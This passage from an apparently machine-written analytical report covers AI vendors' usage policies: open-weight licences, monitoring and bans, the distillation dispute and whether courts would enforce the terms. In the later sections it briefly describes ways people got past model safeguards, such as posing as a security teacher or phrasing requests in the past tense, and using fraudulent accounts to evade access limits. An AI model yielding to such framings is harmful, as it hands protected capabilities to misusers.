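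Companies can rule out such claims in advance, and two of these three have done so. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had "no intended third-party beneficiaries". AWS also excludes third-party beneficiaries, except under its indemnity clauses. Those clauses protect AWS's affiliates, licensors and staff. Against intellectual property claims, they also protect the customer's staff and directors, but none of the clauses cover a loan applicant.

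Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such exclusion, so whether an outsider can sue depends on the governing law. For a customer in Pakistan, that is California law. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court set three conditions for an outsider's claim. The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and allowing the claim must be consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

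The applicant would probably meet the first condition. For the second, she could point to Anthropic's sentence about protecting individuals, which the contract incorporates by reference. The third is the hardest to meet, because a software firm that signs up for an AI model hardly expects to answer in court to every person whose loan application its customers refuse. The facts of *Goonewardene* don't help her either. An employee who claimed unpaid wages sued the payroll company that her employer used, and the court held that the employer had hired the company for the employer's own benefit, not the employee's. A lender that buys screening software is in much the same position as that employer.

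Winning this argument might not help her much. The Karachi firm promised to follow the usage policy, so she could sue the firm but not the lender that refused her. She couldn't sue Anthropic for failing to enforce the policy, because Anthropic reserves the right to suspend customers but doesn't promise to do so. She would also have to find out that the contract exists. The lender must tell her that AI was involved, but Anthropic doesn't require anyone to name Claude or Anthropic.

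A vendor could largely solve this problem by adding one sentence to its terms that lets affected people enforce the rules on review and disclosure. The EU's standard contractual clauses already give people this kind of right over their personal data. AWS includes those clauses in its service terms, but they apply only where the GDPR does.

### Switching to an open-weight model

The Karachi firm can avoid Anthropic's rules by changing models. Bedrock also offers Qwen models from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. AWS sells these itself and attaches the models' public licences. If the firm switched its app from Claude to Qwen, it would no longer have to tell applicants about the AI, though AWS's policy would still require human oversight. If it then downloaded Qwen and ran it on its own computers, AWS's policy would no longer apply either.

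The firm can do this because Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it without Alibaba's servers. The rules for such a model are mainly in its licence, and licences differ greatly in what they restrict.

Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy. Responsible AI licences (RAILs), such as the one the research project BigScience used for its BLOOM model, also list forbidden uses. RAILs require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the next user, much like a flow-down clause. Meta has presented its policy as a protection for affected persons. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as healthcare and housing, Meta answered in part that its policy for Llama 2 "prohibits specific high risk use cases" (Henderson and Lemley,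 2025, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

Other developers use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both written for ordinary software. These let people use, change and share a model for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. The lack of restrictions is deliberate, since the open-source movement's definition rules out licences that discriminate between fields of use. Under it, a lender, a hospital and a police force must all get the same rights.

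A developer can still publish a separate usage policy for a model under one of these licences, but it may have little legal effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy, because it grants broad rights without conditions on use and lists all the conditions for sharing. If a policy forbids something the licence allows, they expect the licence to prevail in many cases. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for Qwen, but most Qwen models come with an Apache licence, and neither the licences nor the models' description pages mention the policy.

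### How many open models restrict use

Chae and colleagues also measured how common such restrictions are. They took the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. They checked each model's description page, or model card, for a licence, a usage policy and safety information.

| What the study found | Models | Share of the 500 |
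|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63) | 307 | 61.4% |
| A usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Of the 106 models with a usage policy, 89 had it in a custom licence, such as Llama's. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, whose model cards refer to a separate policy. Many more developers describe a model's risks than forbid particular uses of it.

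The result depends partly on whether to count the usage policy for Qwen, which makes up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because the models' documents don't refer to it. Including it would almost double the share of models with a policy, to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right for a study of rules that might bind someone, since a person could easily download Qwen without learning that the policy exists.

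The study found practically no relationship between a model's number of downloads and how much its card covered safety. Coverage depended much more on the developer. Meta and Google usually wrote a good deal about safety, and Alibaba wrote little.

The study counts models rather than uses, so its 21.2% figure doesn't mean that usage policies cover a fifth of what people do with open models. A company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers. The study also doesn't measure whether anyone follows the policies.

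### Why restrictions disappear when models are copied

Even a model released with restrictions can lose them when someone passes it on. Suppose a programmer adapts Llama to Urdu and uploads the result without Meta's licence, and the Karachi firm downloads that version. The programmer has broken the licence, which requires anyone who distributes the model to include a copy. But the firm has made no agreement with Meta and may not know about the restrictions.

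Copyright would solve this problem for most creative works. A contract binds only those who accept it, but copyright applies to everyone, so a publisher can stop a stranger from selling pirated copies of a novel. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't protect model weights. If they are right, Meta may have no claim against the Karachi firm, however clearly it worded the original licence. Chae and colleagues also think weights are unlikely to qualify, since copyright requires a human author, but they note that there is no settled precedent.

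Restrictions can also get lost by accident. Chae and colleagues describe a "documentation decay problem", in which safety information becomes detached from a model as people adapt and republish it. Some models inherit terms from more than one source. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other developers' models on its own model's output, and each comes under both the MIT licence and the original developer's licence. A firm that notices only the MIT licence could easily miss restrictions in the other.

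Developers of open models also have few practical ways to respond. Anthropic can cut off the Karachi firm's access to Claude, but Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer and will rarely know what it is used for. Refusals trained into the models don't fully make up for this. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that nothing reliably prevented harmful changes to a model once its weights were public, though researchers were working on ways to make them harder and more expensive.

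Chae and colleagues propose a version of the Apache licence rewritten for AI models, with a usage policy attached. They also suggest cryptographically signed model cards, to make it easier to trace a model's rules through each new version. These would help a firm that wants to follow the rules but doesn't know them. They also want sites like Hugging Face to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Removal would work even if the licence were unenforceable, because the site controls its own pages, but it wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

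None of these proposals would give the applicant in Lahore a right to sue. If the Karachi firm runs an Apache-licensed model on its own computers, nobody has promised a vendor that a person will review her score, and no vendor can cut off the app if that review doesn't happen.

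## How vendors detect breaches and punish them

A vendor that runs a model on servers it controls can check what customers do with the model and cut them off, which Meta can't do with a downloaded copy of Llama. OpenAI used to do much of this checking in advance. Developers had to register their applications and, for a time, wait for approval. In November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration and began monitoring for violations instead, and most customers can now start straight away.

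### Screening and human review

Most screening is automatic. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories such as harmless or possibly fraudulent; reasoning models, which can work through less obvious cases step by step; and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI's staff also review some activity, and users and outsiders can report violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of automated detection and user reports.

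Figures on child abuse material give some idea of which detection tools find the most. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases (Anthropic, 2026). Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images produced 2,018. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period, but OpenAI has far more users, so the gap doesn't show that it screens better.

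A vendor can also block a single answer without punishing the user. Anthropic's products may block an output in real time, and under its new policy a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, a nurse who asks about fatal doses might get no answer but keep her account.

These methods examine what people type and what the model replies, so they suit rules about content. If someone asks for help designing a rifle, the request itself is the evidence. The methods work much less well for the rules on loan decisions, which would help a loan applicant most but are among the hardest for a vendor to check. Prompts from the Karachi firm's app could show that Claude is rating borrowers, but not whether a loan officer thought about the rating or told the applicant about the AI. Anthropic invites people to report harmful outputs by email, but an applicant who doesn't know that Claude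 produced her score has no reason to write.

Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* warns that closer monitoring could lead to more refusals of harmless requests and, where data protection is inadequate, to privacy violations. If Anthropic's staff read loan files to check on a lender, for example, more strangers would see applicants' bank statements.

### From a warning to an appeal

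Anthropic can respond to a breach with a warning, throttling (slowing down a customer's requests), other limits, suspension or termination. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. One careless lender could therefore lead to a warning for the Karachi firm, even if the firm's other 19 customers followed the rules. Anthropic can also respond to unusual activity by putting a whole organisation on hold, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

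OpenAI's policy is less specific, stating that people who break its rules may lose access or face "other penalties". Mistral AI's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, provides for temporary suspension, permanent termination and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities. None of these policies guarantees a warning first, although Anthropic gives "repeated violations" as a typical reason for a ban.

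Klyman notes that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require vendors to act against illegal use, including through warnings, limits on functions and suspension. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to disclose their usage policies to the regulator and to companies that build on their models, but it doesn't require them to enforce those policies.

A banned Anthropic user can log in to fill out an appeal form, delete the account or export data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The Safeguards team, which enforces the policy, also handles appeals. OpenAI accepts appeals too and promises to "work to make things right" if it has made a mistake.

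A user can lose an account through a software fault and then lose the appeal as well. In 2026 rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had shut down accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and told users who were still locked out to open a support ticket. One thread can't show how common this is.

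### Acting on suspicion

On 12 November 2026 Anthropic lowered the threshold for all its penalties from "if we learn that you have violated" the rules to "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. Rijo, who compared the two versions of the policy, points out that the new one also adds two milder responses, warnings and limits.

The new wording may simply describe what Anthropic was already doing. A classifier estimates how likely a violation is, so Anthropic probably imposed many earlier bans without knowing that a violation had occurred. Still, the change weakens a banned customer's position. Under the old policy, a firm could argue that Anthropic had no right to act because no violation had happened. Now it would have to show that Anthropic didn't suspect one, which is very hard.

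OpenAI's terms let it withhold access if it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people. Anthropic's commercial terms also refer to reasonable belief, so the Karachi firm might still be able to insist that Anthropic have good grounds for acting. The usage policy doesn't contain that safeguard. Most statutes let an authority open an investigation on suspicion but require proof before it imposes a penalty.

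Suspicion is a particular problem for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic allows security testing if the system's owner has authorised it, but a request to find flaws in a bank's website looks much the same whoever sends it, so the real-time safeguards may block authorised testers as well as attackers. The new policy mentions two schemes for such users, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Customers who meet the criteria can apply for adjusted safeguards that allow work the standard ones might block.

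OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules. It considers who the partner is, what they plan to do and which safeguards they have, and may require written terms. These approvals work much like licences from a regulator. A security firm in Lahore may need approval from OpenAI, a California company, before it can fully use the model for work that is already legal in Pakistan.

### Bans and reversals

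Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 versions of its Transparency Hub. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data*, a page on the campaign site No AI Lockout that reproduces Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
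|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. Claude may have gained many users, or someone may have created fake accounts in bulk. A change in what Anthropic counts is less likely to be the cause, because the reports' wording changed before the rise. The 2025 reports mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while those since January 2026 also mention the general terms and the rules on supported regions.

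The latest total works out at about 63,000 bans a day, so a person is unlikely to have reviewed most of them first. Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of the bans, but that isn't its error rate, because only 3 or 4 in every 100 banned users appealed. Some users with a good case probably gave up or went to a competitor instead of appealing. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. All these bans predate the "suspect" wording, so its effect won't show up until the next reports.

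The totals also don't separate fraudsters from people who merely signed up in the wrong country. No AI Lockout found no comparable table for OpenAI. OpenAI does publish the number of government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, these included 146 for the content of users' accounts and 620 for other records.

Both companies also report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to account for how they moderate content. Anthropic's reports under the Act cover enforcement and complaints for some features of its Claude app. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* introduces a report on all of 2025. Europeans get this information because the law requires it, but users in Pakistan depend on what vendors choose to publish.

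### What other vendors disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have published since 2023, compares more companies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Five of these concern usage policies, covering who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ by region.

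All 13 companies disclosed the permitted users and uses, so none scored below 40% on this part of the index. Meta scored 40% because it disclosed none of the other three items. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI disclosed one and scored 60%, Google disclosed two and scored 80%, and only Anthropic disclosed all three and scored 100%. DeepSeek and xAI also scored zero on a separate group of indicators about monitoring after a model's release, which includes whether a company reports incidents of misuse.

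The index measures disclosure, so a company could fully describe a terrible appeals process and still score well. The 2025 edition also dropped the indicators for whether a company gives reasons for its decisions and whether it offers an appeal, both of which matter a great deal to a banned user. In the first edition (2023), only 3 of 10 companies disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification.

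Transparency in general seems to have got worse recently. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the average score at 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. Some of that fall may be because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

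### Cases from 2026

Vendors also publish threat reports about some of the people they have banned. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, among others. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) mentions a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister, and criminals who posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. One small group, probably in China, asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). It also wrote emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations.

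Two cases from June involved political messages. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, also probably from China, whose users posed as Americans and criticised US data centres on several social media platforms. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that they had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. This gave OpenAI evidence that an outside regulator would have struggled to get. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) covers a group that made comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy and asked for help designing systems to monitor social media.

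China has laws on personal data and AI, but it is unlikely to enforce them against its own police for targeting people abroad. In cases like these, a vendor's ban may be the only penalty. But a ban from ChatGPT doesn't take away the social media accounts and other tools that the people in the February report also used, or delete what they have already posted.

Outsiders also can't easily check these reports, because OpenAI holds the logs and chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in exposing a campaign against them. That interest doesn't make its account wrong, and posing as someone else to deceive people would break its rules whatever the topic.

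### Refusing whole countries

Some people can't get an account even though they have done nothing wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of supported countries, and neither has offered its models in China, Russia or Iran. Signing up from an unsupported location is one of three reasons Anthropic gives users for a ban. An appeal can't help a student who really is in Tehran, though it might help someone whose location Anthropic got wrong.

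In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it was extending this exclusion to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that the law in such regions can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

That is a serious concern, but the rule ignores how a company behaves. Anthropic would have to refuse a Chinese-owned lender in Lahore that reviewed every decision carefully and told every applicant about the AI, while a locally owned lender that did neither could keep its account until someone noticed the breach.

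Country exclusions also prevent vendors' rules from applying in some places that lack privacy laws. Iran has no comprehensive privacy law, so Anthropic's rules on surveillance and loan decisions could in theory add a lot of protection there. But because Anthropic excludes Iran, developers there have a strong reason to use open-weight models, many of which come with no rules on use.

### What a ban achieves

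A ban hurts some customers far more than others. The Karachi firm has a registered name, a bank account and 20 lenders that rely on its app, so it could lose a lot of money if Anthropic cut it off for even a week. A scammer with a stock of disposable accounts loses very little. Anthropic bars banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's, but the usual penalty for that is another ban. Banned users can also switch to another vendor or run an open-weight model. Vendors can sue, but they first have to find out who the user is.

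Klyman argues that usage policies can discourage misuse even when enforcement is patchy, because most companies and users aren't bad actors and may follow a clear rule. That is plausible for the Karachi firm, but much less so for a company that stands to gain a lot from breaking the rule, as in the dispute over distillation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict training other models on their models' output. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's output. It said they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, Just Security reports. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

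The US government then took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said distillation let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said it could also strip away the original model's guardrails.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted since late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies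 also alleged that the companies had violated the vendors' terms of use by gaining unauthorised access, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

China rejected the accusations. Its embassy had already called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. Four of the six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not immediately reply to reporters, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

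China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, so the US was applying a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

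The ministry is right that distillation is common, and companies are free to distil their own models or those whose terms allow it. But this doesn't answer the charge that these six companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the vendors' terms. The evidence for that charge comes mainly from the vendors and the US government, both of which have an interest in the outcome. It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

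If the accusations are broadly true, bans did not stop determined companies from breaking the terms on a large scale. Anthropic named three Chinese labs in February 2026, and by October it had attributed campaigns to seven. Better detection could explain some of the increase, and bans may have made distillation slower and more expensive. The 24,000 accounts in the February case equal about 0.2% of the accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how much serious misuse a vendor has prevented.

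## Whether a court would enforce the terms against a user

If a ban isn't enough, a vendor can sue the user for damages (money to cover its losses) or an injunction (a court order to stop). Henderson and Lemley, who teach at Princeton and Stanford, doubt that many such suits would succeed in the United States. Their analysis also matters in other countries because US law governs many vendors' contracts, including Anthropic's with the Karachi firm.

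As of 2025, no model developer was known to have asked a court for damages or an injunction under its terms of use. At least one has since done so, but no court is known to have decided whether a usage policy is enforceable. Predictions still depend mostly on rulings about websites, databases and ordinary software.

### Whether the user agreed

A court would first ask whether a contract exists. Most US courts accept that people can agree to a website's terms just by using the site, as long as the site gives them reasonable notice and makes the link to the terms conspicuous. Courts differ on how much notice is enough.

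In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit set a stricter standard for enforcing online terms in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and in other western states. The court distinguished several kinds of online contract. In a clickwrap, users must click or tick something to accept the terms, and courts normally enforce these contracts. In a browsewrap, the site posts its terms somewhere and treats every visitor as having accepted them, and courts normally refuse to enforce these. A sign-in wrap falls between the two, with a line near the sign-up button saying that continuing means accepting the terms, but no separate step for accepting them.

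Katherine Chabolla sued ClassPass, a company that sells fitness classes, and ClassPass replied that its terms required arbitration. The three screens in its sign-up process most resembled a sign-in wrap. A majority of the Ninth Circuit judges held that none of the screens had created a contract. The same court reached a similar result two months later in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, although one judge urged it to reconsider and find a "more sensical approach", according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* (2025).

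Other judges have been more lenient. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) compares these two rulings with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, in which the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states upheld a sign-in wrap. The law firm expects the look of the sign-up screen to decide most cases. The stricter approach may not last even in California. Goldman's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026) discusses a later suit over unredeemable ClassPass credits, in which a trial judge seems to have been more lenient.

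The categories are also hard to apply. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, says the whole scheme "is trash and needs to be abandoned". Henderson and Lemley's article lends some support to this view, because they call ChatGPT's notice a sign-in wrap in the text and a browsewrap in the caption to a screenshot of it.

AI vendors can mostly avoid disputes over whether users agreed to their terms by making them click to accept. When Henderson and Lemley checked, Anthropic required people to accept its terms to create a Claude account, and Meta required the same of anyone downloading Llama from its official source. A business like the Karachi firm, which has an account and pays monthly bills under its contract, would struggle to argue that it had never agreed.

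Vendors have a much weaker claim against people who never sign up. In October 2024, anyone could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because the company could collect them without logging in. A policy that a developer posts separately from an open model's licence is also harder to enforce. Chae and colleagues point out that such a policy needs the user's agreement, or at least proper notice, whereas an open-source licence can work without either.

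Someone who gets a model's answers second-hand hasn't agreed to the vendor's terms either. Suppose the university in Lahore that wants to train an Urdu chatbot finds a collection of Claude's answers on a public website. Whoever posted it may have broken Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic has no contract with the university. Researchers regularly publish such collections, and some people add model output to datasets without telling anyone.

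### Whether the vendor owns anything it can license

If Anthropic owned the copyright in Claude's answers, it could sue the university without having a contract with it. Copyright would also strengthen Anthropic's position against its own customers. Software companies often enforce a licence by arguing that someone who breaks the licence's conditions has lost permission to copy the program, and so is infringing copyright.

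A vendor probably couldn't use copyright to enforce its terms over a model's answers, because US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the machine decides on the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. A user who edits the result heavily may own the human contribution, but that gives the vendor no rights. Vendors' terms also give the user any rights the vendor has in the output. Anthropic does this only for users who comply with its terms, but the condition has little effect if there are no rights to give.

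Whether copyright protects model weights is a closer question. Engineers choose the training data and methods and can steer a model towards certain behaviour, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. US law also denies copyright to procedures and methods of operation, and Henderson and Lemley think weights mainly fall into that category.

One argument for copyright in a model's weights is that copyright covers a program's machine code, which is also a long string of numbers. One reply is that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights aren't. That reply seems right, but judges may hesitate to leave such an expensive product without protection.

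A vendor could instead claim copyright in its training data as a compilation. But vendors don't own most of that data, and collecting everything available online involves little creative selection. A vendor would also have to argue that its model contains the works it was trained on, which is what authors and publishers argue when they sue vendors for infringement. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

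### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A vendor without copyright in its model's answers has to rely on its contract, but federal law may prevent a court from enforcing even a valid contract. Contract law in the United States is state law, and Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights equivalent to copyright. A user could therefore argue that a term against copying the answers creates such a right and is unenforceable.

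Federal copyright law can preempt the vendor's contract claim even though the AI's answers have no copyright. Courts generally apply preemption to any material of a kind that copyright covers, such as text or images, even if a particular item isn't protected. Otherwise, states could enforce private rights over facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone to use. No court has directly decided whether this rule covers machine-written text, though Henderson and Lemley expect it to.

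Most courts decide whether a right is equivalent to copyright by looking for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from a claim about copying. They disagree about whether a contract always supplies one.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case in vendors' favour. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM, and the licence inside the box prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and offered the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while "a simple two-party contract" restricts only those who agree to it. On this view, the agreement is the extra element, so preemption almost never defeats a contract. Many courts have followed *ProCD*.

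In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), by contrast, the appeals court in New York rejected a claim for breach of terms of service. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius sued under its terms because it didn't own the songs. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright covers. Henderson and Lemley consider the facts almost identical to distillation, since in both situations a company that doesn't own some text uses its terms to stop a rival from copying it. But the court decided *Genius* in a summary order, a short ruling that doesn't bind it in later cases.

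*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) relied on a second kind of preemption, which asks whether a state-law claim would obstruct the purposes of federal law. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, Elon Musk's social network, and sold them. Judge William Alsup, in California, held that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system" of its own, for three reasons:

- X's users own their posts and only license them to X, so X had no right to exclude others from them.
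- Enforcing the terms would remove fair use, the rule that lets people use copyrighted works without permission for certain purposes.
- The terms would lock up material that Congress meant to leave free, such as user names and counts of likes.

Alsup's reasoning concerned the standard terms that X imposes on hundreds of millions of people, and he left out negotiated contracts between sophisticated parties. A ban on distillation in an individually negotiated enterprise agreement would therefore be safer than the same ban in a clickwrap agreement. Alsup was also a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

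The outcome may depend on where the vendor sues. The appeals courts in New York and Cincinnati reject the *ProCD* approach, and the Ninth Circuit's position is unclear. xAI's terms send disputes to Texas. Courts there have generally been more willing to enforce contracts, although the appeals court there once refused to enforce a ban on decompiling software (turning a program back into readable code).

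### Competition and harmful use

Preemption threatens some parts of a usage policy much more than others, and Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the most vulnerable. If the university in Lahore had its own Claude account and trained its chatbot on Claude's answers, Anthropic's complaint would be about copying text and making something new from it, both of which copyright law already governs.

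All three of Alsup's reasons would help the university. Anthropic would be controlling text that probably has no owner, after telling users that any rights in it were theirs. It would also be denying the university the fair use defence that AI vendors themselves rely on when they train on other people's work.

Bans on competition also face objections unrelated to copyright. California generally voids agreements not to compete. US courts give companies wide freedom to choose their customers, but are more suspicious when a company will deal only with those who promise not to become rivals. OpenAI's ban on training "alternatives to or substitutes for" its models looks vulnerable for this reason. Anthropic's rule differs somewhat because it covers any AI model, but a judge might see that as worse.

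Bans on harmful use have a better chance of being enforced because the harm usually lies in something other than copying. A rule against impersonation protects people's identities, and a rule against malicious code protects computers. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line when it let a group of surfers sue the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch over the use of their identities, even though copyright covered the photograph involved. The company had used the photograph in an advertising campaign, named the surfers and sold shirts like theirs.

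Henderson and Lemley test the argument on a hypothetical disinformation group that pastes social media posts into ChatGPT, copies the replies and posts them to mislead real users. OpenAI's claim might fail because this involves a lot of copying. But OpenAI could answer that it objects to the deception and the damage to its reputation, whatever text the group used.

Courts would not enforce every rule about bad behaviour. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened to collect money from users who infringed someone else's intellectual property. That term was so close to copyright law that a court could well reject it. If other judges adopt Alsup's approach, they might also strike down some rules on harmful use. However, Alsup said that the Copyright Act shouldn't displace state privacy laws, and courts may be reluctant to help someone who used a model to deceive voters.

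Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review loan recommendations should be safer still. It doesn't restrict copying, so a court would have little reason to treat it as a private copyright.

### Hacking and circumvention laws

A vendor might avoid some of these difficulties by relying on a statute. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which also allows civil suits. It covers people who break into a computer and those who "exceed authorized access". For years, many courts applied that phrase to anyone who used a website in a way its owner had forbidden, which gave terms of service nearly the force of criminal law.

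The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence plate database for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he had permission to use the database for his work. Under this ruling, the Act covers someone who enters a part of a system that is off limits to them, but not someone who misuses a part they may enter. It therefore doesn't cover a loan officer who approves Claude's scores without reading them.

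It is less clear whether using prompts to get past a model's safeguards counts as hacking. A model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool might write one if the user pretends to be teaching a security class. Some legal scholars have argued that a refusal works like a locked door, so getting past it could violate the CFAA. Henderson and Lemley find this unconvincing, because the user has only reworded a request. The CFAA does still cover getting around a login, so the fraudulent accounts in the distillation dispute may give vendors a better claim than the distillation itself.

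Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. It also bans tools designed to defeat measures that prevent copying. But a model's answers probably aren't copyrighted works. A model's safeguards also don't closely resemble the measures the section describes, since people have got past them by putting a request in the past tense. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards isn't circumvention under section 1201.

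A vendor could argue that its safeguards stop the model from reciting copyrighted books it has memorised. That would bring the claim closer to what section 1201 covers, but the vendor would be admitting in court that its model contains those books.

Trespass to chattels, a civil wrong that covers interference with someone's property, has also become less useful. The California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a company must show harm to its computers or to its legal interest in them, not just unwelcome messages or lost business. X later met this standard at an early stage of its case against Bright Data by alleging that scraping had caused server failures. An AI vendor would need evidence of similar harm, but ordinary distillation may affect its servers in the same way as any other paid use.

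### What a vendor could win or lose

Even a vendor that wins on all these points might recover little. Courts usually award damages for loss the plaintiff can prove. If the lender in Lahore ignores the review rule, the applicant may lose a loan, but Anthropic loses nothing it could easily measure. The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms would normally apply too.

A vendor that sues over distillation could claim a much larger loss, but it would have to show how many customers it had lost to the rival model and how many of those losses were due to the copying. Alsup thought X hadn't shown an injury from the scraping of posts it didn't own, and a vendor that disclaims ownership of its model's answers would face the same objection.

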